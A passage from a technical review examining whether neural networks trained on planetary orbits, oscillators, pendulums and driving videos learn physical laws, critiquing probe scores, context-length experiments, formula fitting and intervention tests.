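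With 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, the formula predicts a missing share of about a ten-millionth. The released network's share is 0.14, so by this formula a shortage of data can't explain its poor map. But the formula comes from a different dataset and from at most 100 million tokens, so it may not apply to this network. Another possibility is that planets rarely visit the bins near the edges of the grid, so those embeddings stay close to random.

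### Continuous coordinates and noisy histories

An alternative to bins is to give the network x and y as numbers and train it on the squared distance between its prediction and the true position. Nearby inputs then automatically have similar representations, and small errors produce a smaller loss than large ones. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the continuous network's worse performance to long forecasts. Its errors were small at first, but each prediction became part of the next input, and the errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the star or flew off to infinity.

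A network that trains only on exact histories never learns to recover from a slightly wrong one. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training and kept the true next position as the target:

$$L=\sum_i\left|\mathbf{r}_{i+1}-f\left(\mathbf{r}_i+\sigma\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_i,\ \mathbf{r}_{i-1}+\sigma\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_{i-1},\ \dots\right)\right|^2$$

Here f is the network, each ε is a fresh random vector, and σ sets the size of the noise. Each network received 50 positions and generated the next 50. Moderate noise, σ = 0.1, gave the most accurate paths. With less noise, errors still accumulated, and with much more, the noise obscured the orbit.

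Continuous coordinates with the best noise level did better than binned coordinates with the best number of bins at every training set size. Without noise, continuous coordinates could do worse than bins when there was a lot of data. This probably explains the earlier result, since Vafa and colleagues had a very large training set.

These repairs made the forecasts better, but they did not produce a network that favoured force. That took a change in context length.

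### Two positions or a hundred

A Newtonian model needs only the last two positions. Liu and colleagues therefore trained some networks with a context length of 2 and others with longer contexts, up to 100, and fitted linear probes for two groups of quantities.

The Newtonian group contained the size of the force and its x and y components. The Keplerian group contained half the ellipse's long axis, half its short axis, and the two components of the *Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector*. This vector points from the star toward the planet's closest approach, and its length equals the orbit's eccentricity when GM = 1 and the planet has unit mass.

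| Quantities | R² with 2 positions | R² with 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The paper calls the change from one pattern to the other a phase transition, and Liu calls it "sharp" in his post. In physics, a phase transition usually means an abrupt change at a threshold, as when water freezes. The paper's appendix describes a more gradual change, in which each increase in context length makes the network somewhat more Keplerian and less Newtonian. One caption there swaps the two models by mistake. These results are evidence of a trade-off between the two sets of scores. A monotonic change can still be steep, but a threshold would need separate evidence.

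Longer contexts also gave lower forecast errors, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse's robustness to noise. This makes sense because noise hides the force almost completely when only two past positions are used. If each coordinate of those positions has an error of 0.1, continuing the planet's motion in a straight line gives an error of about 0.22 per coordinate. At a distance of 1 and a time step of 0.2, gravity moves the planet only 0.04 away from that line. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages much of the noise away, so minimizing squared error favors the ellipse when the network has a long history.

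The experiment shows, as the fine-tuning tests could not, that an accurate predictor's unmodified hidden states can represent the geometry of the orbit more explicitly than the force. Until then, such a Keplerian network was known only as a plausible explanation for the failures of the model that Vafa and colleagues trained.

This is only a plausible explanation for the original transformer, because the new networks were trained differently. They received continuous coordinates, one time step and one value of GM, while the original had binned coordinates, two time steps and stars of different masses. In his post, Liu calls the original transformer Keplerian but notes that he is passing over the tokenisation details. According to the paper, those details are decisive, because a network needs spatial smoothness to learn any world model.

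The short context also depends on GM being fixed. Two positions give a velocity but no acceleration, so a network can't use them to infer how strongly an unfamiliar star pulls. If the stars' masses varied, it would need at least three positions. The training method that produced the 0.999 would therefore have to change to work on the original dataset.

### Does 0.9 mean that force is absent?

Liu and colleagues say that the long-context network "partially captures" the force. They report a score of 0.9 but no baselines, either for the raw positions or for an untrained network, so it is unclear how impressive the score is. Some of the missing numbers can be derived from geometry.

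The raw-input baseline for the size of the force is zero. Rotating an orbit by 180° changes the sign of every coordinate but not the size of the force, so no weighted sum of coordinates can track it across orbits of random orientation. The same argument applies to the lengths of the ellipse's axes. A score of 0.9 or more on any of these quantities means the network has computed some nonlinear function of the positions.

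The components of the force are easier to decode. For randomly oriented orbits with a long axis of length 2 and an eccentricity of 0.5, the best weighted sum of the last two positions explains about 33% of the variance in the force vector if half the planets travel clockwise. It explains 78% if they all travel anticlockwise, because the velocity turned through a right angle then points roughly towards the star. The mix of directions in the simulation can therefore more than double the baseline, regardless of what the model has learned.

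The planet's average position can also reveal much of the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector. Over a complete orbit, this average lies on the opposite side of the star from the closest approach, at a distance of 1.5 times the eccentricity times the semi-major axis. If the semi-major axis varies uniformly between 0.5 and 2, independently of the eccentricity, the average alone predicts the vector with an R² of 0.89. The long-context network's R² of 0.998 is therefore a smaller improvement than it appears to be without this baseline.

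R² is also hard to interpret for a quantity that varies as much as gravity, because it depends on squared errors and a few close passages to the star contribute most of the variance. The mean squared acceleration is 1 on a circle of radius 1 and about 270 on an ellipse with a long axis of length 1 and an eccentricity of 0.8. A network with a score of 0.9 might represent the force well along most of every orbit and fail only near the star. Conversely, if a component of the force has a standard deviation of 2, a score of 0.999 is still compatible with a typical error of 0.06, which is a quarter of the true acceleration at distance 2.

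*The Observer Effect in World Models* draws a more favorable conclusion from a similar number. A linear probe was applied to the frozen hidden states of a transformer of the original size, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force on orbits outside the training range, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw input. Those correlations correspond to an R² of at most 0.83 and 0.20. Responding to Liu and colleagues' result, the paper argues that ordinary training already encodes the physics approximately, without their three changes.

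The gap above the raw input is decent evidence that force becomes easier to decode inside the network, though the gap may be somewhat inflated because the paper chose its layer by comparing scores on the test orbits. A Keplerian network also has to transform positions nonlinearly, and force may become easier to decode as a by-product, so the gap doesn't show that an inverse-square law is "emerging".

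The long-context network's score of 0.9 on force supports the claim that it represents the ellipse in a more accessible form than the force, but doesn't show that the force is absent. The two-position network has the same ambiguity in reverse. It scores about 0.9 on the ellipse, and nobody takes this as proof that it is partly Keplerian.

### Does 0.999 mean a Newtonian model?

The most obvious alternative explanation for the 0.999 is that the probe itself calculates the acceleration by taking the second difference of positions stored in the hidden state.

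That shortcut can't account for the size of the force, for the symmetry reason above. It can account for the components only when the planet moves a short way between recordings. Take the smaller, more elongated ellipse again. At its closest approach, the planet is at (0.1, 0), where the true acceleration is −100 along the x-axis. With a time step of 0.2, both its previous and its next position have x = −0.288, so the second difference gives

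$$\frac{-0.288-2(0.1)-0.288}{0.2^2}\approx-19.4$$

The planet swings around the star within a single step, so the three positions miss most of the turn. The next table gives the share of variance in the acceleration vector that each readout explains over a full orbit, with the best scale factor.

| Readout | Long axis 2, eccentricity 0.5 | Long axis 1, eccentricity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Current position | 0.31 | 0.03 |
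| Second difference | 0.998 | 0.39 |

The shortcut almost matches the reported score on the gentler orbit without calculating force, but it fails badly on the tighter one. Orbits like the tighter one account for most of the variance in any dataset that includes them. If the data contain many close passages, a probe can reach 0.999 only if the hidden state contains suitable nonlinear functions of position.

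That result supports Liu and colleagues, but a wide untrained network might supply such functions too. Random functions would probably be a poor fit for a force that rises to 100 near the star, so the trained network may well beat this baseline. Running the same probes on untrained networks would show whether it does, and would take little compute.

The close passage also raises a problem for the word "Newtonian". An accurate predictor can't simply plug the decoded force into the one-step rule, which uses the current force to correct a straight-line continuation, because the force changes too much during the step. The straight line leads to (0.488, 0.292), and an acceleration of 100 over a step of 0.2 shifts x by −4, so the rule puts the planet at (−3.51, 0.29). The true next position is (−0.288, 0.292), and the planet never gets farther than 0.9 from its star.

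A network could solve this by taking several smaller steps internally. It could also calculate the ellipse and advance the planet along it, because two successive positions normally determine the whole orbit when GM is fixed. Limiting the context to two positions removes the long history but still allows this Keplerian method. The lower ellipse scores are evidence against it but don't rule it out, because the network might represent the ellipse in a form that a linear probe decodes poorly.

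Each reported score is also the highest from any layer. The probes covered the inputs and outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, and the activations inside the MLPs (the small networks that process each position separately). Picking the maximum tends to inflate a score, but it is very unlikely to turn a poor one into 0.999. A more serious limitation is that the model's prediction may not rely on the layer where force is most decodable. In a model of inverse-square orbits, Liao and Cao found that energy was decodable at 0.80, but replacing the decoded component had almost no effect on the predicted next state. Liu and colleagues' force scores are also correlations, and their paper describes the result as implicit knowledge because the network never outputs Newton's equations.

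The probe scores best support the conclusion that shortening the context made the force much easier to decode from the hidden states. They can't establish that the network is Newtonian, because that is a claim about how it calculates the next position.

### Follow-up experiments

In their ICML 2026 abstract, Liu and colleagues say that simple inductive biases can lead a network to the right model and that "without them, it is impossible to learn". Their experiments show that the three changes worked in combination in one simulated setting, but they are much too narrow to show that nothing else would work. No other group appears to have repeated the context-length experiment on orbits.

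In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins and the long context but changed other parts of the training. In one version, the network predicted each planet's displacement relative to its star. An extra loss trained it to predict how its hidden state for a planet would change, given the planet's next displacement. They then fine-tuned each network on 25 force labels per orbit and compared the predicted and true force directions at 424 other moments.

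The cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force directions averaged 0.337 for the plain network and 0.544 for the modified one (1 would be perfect). A constant error of 57° would also give 0.544, so the modified network's predictions were still poor. It beat the plain network in 13 of 16 cases, but all the force results came from a single pretraining run. The experiment suggests that a network can become better at learning force without a shorter context. It doesn't show whether the original hidden states contained the force, because the networks were fine-tuned first.

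The version that forecast best was again different from the one that did best on force direction. The best forecaster had a component that compared the positions and motions of pairs of bodies, and its forecast error was 0.063 AU², compared with 0.140 AU² for the other version.

Chaotic systems provide weaker evidence about context length. In *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026), a transformer given four past states reproduced the period of the logistic map, a simple equation applied repeatedly, in 73.7% of cases, compared with 24.5% when given 255. But the longer context far exceeded the sequence lengths used in training, so according to the paper, the comparison can't establish that long contexts are themselves a disadvantage.

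Liu doesn't recommend a hard limit on context, because a video generator needs a long memory to keep a scene consistent. In his post, he proposes limiting some attention heads to local context while others attend to all of it. Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, tried a related idea on grids of black and white cells, where each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and the number of black neighbours. The network was given eight frames and had to predict the next eight, under a rule that was not in its training data. A continuation counted as a success only if all 512 predicted cells were correct.

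A small transformer succeeded in 25.8% of cases. Success rose to 99.9% when Guo and Liu added the 3 × 3 neighbourhood from the previous frame to each cell's input, so that each input contained both a situation and its outcome. The network could still use all eight frames, and it needed them to work out the rule. This shows that a network can have local information without losing access to earlier frames, though it doesn't replicate the orbit result. The score also comes from the network's own predictions under unfamiliar rules, so it tests whether the network has worked out the rule more directly than a probe for force does.

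## How can a test tell one law from another?

A test can distinguish two laws only if they imply different results. Probes for position and velocity can't distinguish them, because every law of motion starts from the same state. Researchers have also tried probing for quantities that only one calculation needs, checking whether decoded quantities are consistent with each other, and fitting formulas to a network's outputs or internal signals. The most direct approach is to have the network make a prediction in a case where the rival laws give different results.

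### Quantities that only one method needs

Two programs can give the same answer but calculate different numbers along the way. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, used this to investigate how small transformers predict a *harmonic oscillator*, such as a weight on a spring. The network receives the weight's position x and velocity v at equally spaced moments and predicts the next pair. Without friction, the law is

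$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{bmatrix}x\\v\end{bmatrix}=A\begin{bmatrix}x\\v\end{bmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\-\omega^2&0\end{bmatrix}$$

where ω sets how fast the weight oscillates. Both ω and the time step Δt differ between sequences, so the network has to infer what it needs from the earlier observations.

Kantamneni and colleagues listed three numerical methods that could produce the next state. Each needs its own *intermediate*, a quantity that is neither an input nor an output.

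| Method | How it gets the next state | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | Combines several past states and their rates of change | AΔt |
| Taylor expansion | Adds a series of corrections to the current state | Powers of AΔt (the tests used the third) |
| Matrix exponential | Multiplies the current state by a single matrix | exp(AΔt) |

The multistep and Taylor methods are approximations that work for short steps. Suppose ω = 1 and the weight starts at rest at x = 1. Half a period later it is at x = −1. The matrix exponential gives exactly this, whereas a third-order Taylor expansion gives −3.93. The time steps in the data went up to a full period, so the two approximate methods would fail on many sequences.

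To decide which method a network uses, Kantamneni and colleagues worked out four criteria on an easier task, in which a transformer sees pairs that satisfy y = wx and has to infer w:

1. A probe can recover the intermediate from the hidden states.
2. Networks that represent the intermediate better also predict better.
3. The intermediate explains most of the variation in some hidden state.
4. Changing the intermediate inside the network changes the output as the method predicts.

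Even here, the criteria were hard to meet. Many of the smaller networks had no decodable w. They may produce the second answer without it, because that answer can be written as (y₁/x₁)·x₂ or as (x₂/x₁)·y₁, and only the first calculates w. Kantamneni and colleagues tried to set w to 0.5 in 25 networks of different sizes. They succeeded in 4, partly succeeded in 5 and failed in 16.

The next table gives the scores for the oscillator, with scores for a version with friction in brackets. The fourth row gives the share of 25 networks that still did better than guessing the average after the researchers replaced a hidden state with one rebuilt from the intermediate alone.

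| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe score | 0.66 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.25) | 0.84 (0.54) |
| Correlation with performance | 0.73 (0.44) | 0.74 (0.39) | 0.89 (0.44) |
| Variation explained | 0.42 (0.15) | 0.53 (0.11) | 0.78 (0.16) |
| Networks that survive replacement | 0.44 (none given) | 0.44 (none given) | 0.72 (none given) |

Without friction, the matrix exponential does best on every criterion. A researcher who had considered only the Taylor expansion might have taken its scores of 0.67 and 0.74 as evidence for it. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this interpretation by constructing artificial hidden states from exp(AΔt) alone. The other two intermediates scored about as well on these states as on the real ones, so their scores are probably by-products of the matrix exponential. A probe score for an intermediate is therefore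 much more informative when compared with the scores of its rivals.

The third and fourth rows are not independent evidence, because a replacement that keeps 78% of the variation in a hidden state will normally do less damage than one that keeps 42%, whichever method the network uses. In a second, more convincing intervention, Kantamneni and colleagues rebuilt the hidden state with a different Δt or ω and checked whether the network's predictions changed to match. The matrix exponential again worked best, even in the network whose hidden states the other two intermediates explained best.

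But this result identifies a method of calculation, and the method is compatible with many laws. The matrix exp(AΔt) simply turns one state into the next. If s₀, s₁ and s₂ are three successive states, written as columns, the matrix is

$$M=\begin{bmatrix}\mathbf{s}_1&\mathbf{s}_2\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\mathbf{s}_0&\mathbf{s}_1\end{bmatrix}^{-1}$$

so a network could estimate it from the sequence, much as it estimated w, without ever working out A, ω or Δt. The same calculation works for any system whose next state is a fixed linear function of the current one. That would explain why networks trained on springs that oscillate as they slow down could also predict heavily damped springs, which return to rest without oscillating. Kantamneni and colleagues call this surprising and attribute it to a numerical method that covers both cases.

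The matrix doesn't always determine the law either. If Δt is exactly one period, every state returns to itself, so M is the identity matrix. A spring that oscillates twice as fast would give the same matrix. Yuan and Liu point out more generally that a correct map between recorded moments may not determine the motion between them.

Testing for a law this way requires an intermediate quantity that rival laws don't share. Liu and colleagues came close for orbits by comparing force and ellipse scores, but they compared two methods of prediction under a single law and relied on decodability.

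The approach also works only if the right method is on the list. For the spring with friction, all three intermediates together explained less than a quarter of the variation in the hidden states. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that these networks may use a method that is not on the list. They also offer more mundane explanations, such as that a damped spring soon comes close to rest, where a rough prediction is good enough. The networks had one attention head and at most five layers, and their data had no noise, so the clear result for the frictionless spring may not carry over to larger models.

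*A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) has since examined single-layer transformers on linear and nonlinear systems. It asks whether attention works as a *delay embedding*, which reconstructs a system's state from several past observations. It also raises a complication for anyone who looks for an exact law inside a network. A next-step predictor could in principle learn a slightly altered law whose discrete steps match the recorded data perfectly. For example, take a spring with ω = 1, recorded once per time unit, and the simple rule

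$$x_{i+1}=2x_i-x_{i-1}-k\,x_i$$

The true law suggests k = 1, but the rule reproduces the recordings exactly only if k = 0.919. A network containing 0.919 would have the right constant for its own calculation, but would appear to be off by 8% when compared with the textbook law.

### Relations between decoded quantities

Another idea is to decode several quantities separately and check whether they obey the law together. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did something similar with V-JEPA 2.1 in *Time-JEPA*. They trained it further on videos of driving, robots and people, with synchronised measurements such as a car's speed as extra training targets. They also trained a control version on the same videos without the measurements.

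For the driving videos, they froze the network and fitted separate probes for the car's forward velocity, sideways velocity and rate of turning. They then calculated the car's path from the decoded values. In simplified form, each step updates the heading φ and the position p:

$$\varphi_{k+1}=\varphi_k+\hat{\omega}_k\,\Delta t,\qquad \mathbf{p}_{k+1}=\mathbf{p}_k+R(\varphi_k)\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}_k\,\Delta t$$

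Here ω̂ is the decoded rate of turning, v̂ is the decoded velocity, and R(φ) rotates that velocity into the direction the car faces. In rainy scenes, which the training videos did not include, the calculated endpoint was off by an average of 4.15 metres for the control and 1.86 metres for Time-JEPA. Time-JEPA also did better on similar checks of how quickly a robot's hand moves away from its shoulder and of the distance between the ends of a person's limb.

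Li and colleagues conclude that their encoder captures physical relations more effectively. The smaller errors are good evidence that the probes recover velocity and rotation more accurately, but little evidence about whether the encoder captures the relation, because Li and colleagues supplied it themselves. In a version trained only on driving, the calculated endpoint after 2.95 seconds was more accurate than the prediction of a probe trained on the endpoint directly (errors of 3.65 and 4.41 metres in scenes without rain).

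The relations tested hold under any law of force. A car's displacement is the sum of its velocities over time, whether an engine, a tow rope or a gust of wind moves it. The limb calculation uses the law of cosines, which is a theorem of geometry. Passing these checks therefore couldn't show that a network had learned one law of motion rather than another.

One could run the same check with a real force law, but there is a trap. Suppose one probe decodes a planet's distance r̂ and another decodes the size of its acceleration â. The simulator's labels satisfy a = 1/r², so the amount by which the decoded values violate the law is

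$$\hat{a}-\frac{1}{\hat{r}^2}=(\hat{a}-a)+\left(\frac{1}{r^2}-\frac{1}{\hat{r}^2}\right)$$

Both terms on the right are probe errors. If each probe is accurate to 1%, the decoded values satisfy the inverse-square law to within about 3%, whatever the network computes, because the labels satisfy the law and accurate probes reproduce the labels. A Keplerian network would therefore also pass the test.

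One control is to refit the acceleration probe on labels from a false law, such as 1/r. If the decoded values then match the false law equally well, their earlier agreement with the true law came from the labels.

Testing the probe on a held-out range of states is more informative. Suppose a hidden state contains only the planet's distance from its star. A linear probe for the acceleration, fitted at distances between 1 and 2, would reach an R² of 0.93, because a straight line approximates 1/r² well over that range. At distance 3, the same probe would predict an acceleration of 0.52 away from the star, when the true value is 0.11 toward it. If the network instead calculated the acceleration and always stored it along the same direction, the probe would remain accurate at distance 3. Failure is harder to interpret, since the network might store the correct value in a different format at unfamiliar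 distances.

The held-out range must be new in a way that is relevant to the law. The unfamiliar conditions in *Time-JEPA* were rain, fisheye cameras and a new camera position, which change how a scene looks but not the laws of motion in it.

Another test compares the acceleration decoded at some moment with the acceleration implied by the positions that the network generates next. The probe's labels don't guarantee that the two agree, because the network can generate a wrong path. If the decoded acceleration is 1/4 but the generated path bends as if it were 2, the network isn't using the decoded value to move the planet. Comparing two decoded quantities with each other during a forecast would be a weaker test, because the probes reproduce the relation between their labels as long as the forecast resembles the training data.

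Li and colleagues included one comparison with wrong relations. They calculated the car's endpoint with deliberate mistakes, such as a reversed turning direction, a time shift or velocities from another video. They then measured how often the correct calculation had the smaller error, which would be 50% by chance. Except in rain, the figure was 71–73% for Time-JEPA trained on driving alone and about 65% for its control. For robots, they swapped in the joint angles of the opposite arm, and with Time-JEPA the correct arm had the smaller error only 55–62% of the time. Reconstruction errors can therefore be low even when the evidence for the relation is rather weak. Comparing a relation with alternatives is the right kind of test, but a reversed sign should be easy to reject, and a test of a law would need to use rival laws instead.

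### Formulas fitted to a network

One can search for a relation instead of assuming it. In the best-known success, *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues trained a network on 30 years of NASA data for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals, then extracted Newton's law of gravitation from the network.

They used a *graph network*, which has a node for every body and a link for every pair. One small neural network F, shared by all 465 pairs, calculates a vector for each link from the displacement between the two bodies and one learned number per body. The acceleration of body i is then

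$$\mathbf{a}_i=\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{F}(m_i,m_j,\mathbf{r}_{ij})$$

where m_i is the learned number. This equation is Newton's second law, with F as the force and m_i as the mass. Lemos and colleagues also built in his third law, by giving the two bodies in a pair equal and opposite forces. What remained for the network to learn was how the force depends on distance and mass.

Newton's third law makes it possible to recover the masses. If the pull between a planet and its moon accelerates the moon 80 times as much as the planet, the planet must have 80 times the mass. With the Sun's mass fixed at 1, a chain of such comparisons gives the other masses. The learned masses were off by 9.1% on average, and the worst estimates tended to be for bodies that hardly affect anything else, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons.

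Lemos and colleagues then took 500 input and output pairs from F and searched for a formula with PySR. Out of more than 100 million candidates, the highest score for accuracy and simplicity went to

$$\mathbf{F}=-\frac{G\,m_1m_2}{r^3}\,\mathbf{r}$$

which is Newton's law. When they put this formula in place of F and estimated the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%.

The idea goes back to *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), which pointed out that the signals along a graph network's links correspond to forces and that adding them corresponds to superposing forces. According to the review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), later work used the same method to find a new formula that predicts the concentration of dark matter from nearby cosmic structures.

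The solar-system result shows that a network with a built-in component for pairwise forces can learn gravity in that component from real observations. It provides little evidence about whether a plain transformer would learn gravity, and Lemos and colleagues state that the built-in laws and spherical symmetry made the discovery possible. They also trained the network on accelerations, whereas an orbit predictor trains on positions. No component of a transformer is designed to represent force, so a researcher has to find a force representation with a probe or create one by fine-tuning, as Vafa and colleagues did before their formula search returned nonsense. The results also depend on which operations the search allows. Lemos and colleagues allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so their search could not have returned nested sines.

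A fitted formula can also be more accurate than the network it came from. The graph network's forecasts drifted from the true orbits after several months, while the formula's stayed accurate for longer. Lemos and colleagues expect the formula to hold at any scale, but the network to hold only where its inputs resemble the training data. The search is biased toward simple expressions, and that bias helps turn an approximate force into an exact law. Crediting the network itself with the law would require testing F at distances absent from its training data.

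One could fit a formula to the accelerations implied by an orbit predictor's predicted positions, without examining its internal signals. On familiar orbits with short time steps, this would give the inverse-square law for any accurate predictor, whether Keplerian or Newtonian, because both predict the same ellipses with the same timing.

### Predictions where the laws disagree

Inverse-square attraction and a linear restoring force can share a circular orbit, but they move a body released from rest at radius 2 differently, with inward accelerations of 1/4 and 2. Over a short time t, a body with acceleration a moves about at²/2, so after 0.2 time units it has moved

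$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0.2^2=0.005\qquad\text{or}\qquad\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2\cdot 0.2^2=0.040$$

The exact gap, from the calculations of Yuan and Liu, is 0.0349.

To run the test, we give the model a body at rest at (2, 0), ask for its position 0.2 time units later, and check which of the two values is closer to the predicted inward movement. The dividing line is the midpoint of the two values, about 0.022. If the model follows one of these laws, the test identifies it correctly as long as the prediction is within 0.017 of that law's value. A larger error could put the prediction on the wrong side of the line.

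That threshold works only if the two laws are the only options, and adding candidates makes the test harder. A model that ignored forces would put the body at (2, 0), and since 0 is closer to 0.005 than to 0.040, the test would classify it as following the inverse-square law.

| Rule | Acceleration at radius 2 | Inward movement after 0.2 time units |
|---|---|---|
| No force | 0 | 0 |
| Attraction of 1/r² | 1/4 | 0.005 |
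| Attraction of 1/r | 1/2 | 0.010 |
| Restoring force r | 2 | 0.040 |

Separating the inverse-square law from its neighbours in this table requires a model error below 0.0025, a seventh of the earlier limit. Waiting longer helps, because the gap between the original two laws grows almost ninefold, to 0.304, after 0.6 time units. But a model that moves in steps of 0.2 would have to use its own predictions as input twice to get that far, and its errors would grow too.

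A model that receives only positions is also harder to test, because a single position doesn't show that the body is at rest. Given the body's real history, a network could answer correctly by copying an earlier position. If the body had been moving freely and came to rest for an instant at radius 2, its path would be symmetric in time, so its position 0.2 time units before that instant would be the same as its position 0.2 time units after it.

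One can instead enter (2, 0) twice, which favours neither law. In a Newtonian model, this input describes a body that rose slightly and fell back between the two recordings, so it is already moving inwards at the second. The expected movements are then about 0.010 and 0.080, twice as large as for a release from rest. The error must stay below about 0.035.

The laws that the orbit predictor of Vafa and colleagues can distinguish also depend on its bins, which are 0.014 AU wide. With a repeated position 2 AU from a star like the Sun and a step of one week, the movement would be about 0.004 AU under the inverse-square law and 0.029 AU under the other law. The predictor could in principle distinguish these two laws from each other, but it couldn't reliably distinguish the inverse-square law from no force, because the movement is smaller than a bin.

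The more serious problem is that the query may lie outside the training range. Orbits that reach radius 2 are common in the data of Liu and colleagues, but no planet in the data is ever at rest, because it would fall straight into the star. A network that applies the inverse-square law correctly on every orbit it was trained on might still give a wildly wrong answer for a planet at rest, because it has never received such an input. Its average error on ordinary orbits doesn't tell us whether it meets the threshold for this query.

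Moving the query into the training range removes this problem but makes the test much less useful. A planet at the far end of an ellipse with a long axis of 2.5 and an eccentricity of 0.6 is also at radius 2, with a sideways speed of 0.45. The two laws again imply accelerations of 1/4 and 2. But if a network was trained on inverse-square orbits, its training data included many planets in nearly this state, so it can get the answer right by interpolating between them.

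A control query can help to interpret a wrong answer at radius 2. Under both laws, a body released from rest at radius 1 moves inwards by about 0.020 in 0.2 time units, with a difference of only 0.0002. If the network gets this wrong, it probably can't handle bodies at rest, so its answer at radius 2 is weak evidence about the force law. A wrong answer there is stronger evidence if the network gets the control right.

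A stronger control trains two networks of the same design on varied orbits, one under the inverse-square law and the other under the restoring force, then gives both the same query. If each predicts the motion required by the law it was trained on, the query can detect the difference that training made. If both give the same answer, that answer comes from the architecture or the way the query is encoded, and the test can't tell the two laws apart. This control would require one extra training run, and none of the orbit studies discussed so far has reported it.

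Even a clear success would show the pull at only one distance. Repeating the release at many distances would give the force as a function of r, as a law requires, but the weaker the pull, the more accuracy is needed. At radius 3, the movement under the inverse-square law is only 0.002.

The release test also can't distinguish a Newtonian model from a Keplerian one. A straight fall towards the star is the limiting case of a thin ellipse, so a model that calculates ellipses can predict it correctly without using a force. Telling the two models apart requires disturbing the orbit. Suppose a push raises the speed of a planet on the unit circle from 1 to 1.2, and the model is given one position after the push. At the next step, the planet will be about 0.08 units from where the old circle would have put it, and a Keplerian model that fits one ellipse to 100 past positions will miss by about that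 much.

This query is also outside the training range, because nothing pushes the planets in the training data. Training therefore never required a network with a long context to discount old positions in favour of new ones. A wrong answer would show how the network uses its history, but the network might learn to respond correctly if some of its training orbits included a push.

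## If a model uses a decoded quantity, does it have the law?

An *intervention* changes part of a hidden state to test whether the output depends on that part. A positive result shows that a model uses a quantity such as energy, but not that it has the law. A model can also follow the law without using energy.

### Swapping the energy of two pendulums

Liao and Cao tested for use with a single step of prediction. Their main example is a small network that receives a pendulum's angle and angular velocity and predicts both a moment later. The test works like this:

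1. Fit a linear probe for energy, and let û be the direction of its weights, scaled to length 1.
2. Pick two states at random, a target s and a donor s′, and replace the target's component along û with the donor's:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}(s)+\hat{\mathbf{u}}\left[\hat{\mathbf{u}}\cdot\mathbf{h}(s')-\hat{\mathbf{u}}\cdot\mathbf{h}(s)\right]$$

3. Run the rest of the network from h′ and record the change in its output.
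4. Repeat this for many pairs, and correlate the change in output with the difference in energy between donor and target.

A correlation near 1 means the output follows the donor's energy. Two control experiments repeated the swap, one along a random direction and the other along a probe fitted to shuffled labels.

They then made the same swaps but measured the output of a small readout they trained on the frozen hidden states to predict the quantity itself or an equivalent. For the pendulum, the readout's output was the largest angle of the swing, which the energy determines.

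| System | Decoded quantity | Probe R² | Correlation, next state | Correlation, trained readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.97 |
| Central force | Angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.02 | +1.00 |
| Kepler orbits | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| Kepler orbits | Angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.04 | +0.35 |
| Poseidon-B | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | +0.06 | +0.85 |

(Angular momentum, xv_y − yv_x, stays constant along an orbit, as energy does. Poseidon-B is a model of fluid flow with 158 million parameters, which another group had trained.)

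Liao and Cao conclude that these networks contain the quantity but don't use it to predict the next state, and that the training objective determines whether a network uses it.

It is unclear why the last column gives +1.00 in the second row and +0.35 in the fourth, since both rows concern the same quantity under the same inverse-square law. The paper describes the Kepler data as chaotic, but a body orbiting a single centre follows a regular ellipse. The wave row lists an R² of 0.99 for energy, while the text gives 0.13 for the network that predicts the next state. The 0.99 apparently comes from a different network, trained on an energy target, so the wave row doesn't show a predictor failing to use a decodable quantity.

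### A readout trained to report energy

The high correlations in the last column are close to automatic. Suppose the readout is linear and has the same weights w as the probe. The swap then changes its output by

$$\Delta g=\mathbf{w}\cdot\left[\mathbf{h}(s')-\mathbf{h}(s)\right]$$

which is the difference between the two decoded energies. If the probe is accurate, this must correlate almost perfectly with the true difference, whatever the original network does with energy.

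Liao and Cao anticipate this objection and give three answers. The first is that the hidden states, the probe and the swap are identical in both tests, so the different results can't come from the representation. That is correct, and it shows that "use" only makes sense relative to a particular output. But the +0.97 is a result for the new readout, not the pendulum predictor, which they did not retrain for this comparison. It is most useful as a positive control confirming that the swap transfers information about energy.

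The second answer keeps the quantity fixed and changes the formula for the output. When the total momentum P was swapped for two bodies joined by a spring, the reported correlation was −1.02 for the predicted velocities and +0.60 for a readout trained to report asinh(P), a curved function of P. A correlation can't be below −1, so the first figure must be an error or some other statistic. The second comes from another readout trained to report the swapped quantity, so the original objection applies to it too.

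The third answer is that the test predicts accuracy outside the training distribution. The evidence comes from twelve models trained on a separate task with a *shortcut*, a cue that gives the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. A probe recovered the relevant quantity at R² = 1.00 from all twelve, but the models that relied on the shortcut had an accuracy of 0.14 on unfamiliar data, while the others had 1.00. The gap between the two kinds of correlation averaged −0.13 in the models that relied on the shortcut and +0.66 in the others, and it correlated with accuracy at 0.97.

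This is a better answer, because decodability couldn't have distinguished the models. But the 0.97 correlation with accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the models form two groups of six, and any measure that separates two tight groups will correlate with accuracy almost perfectly. The evidence is one comparison between two groups, on a task that isn't about predicting motion.

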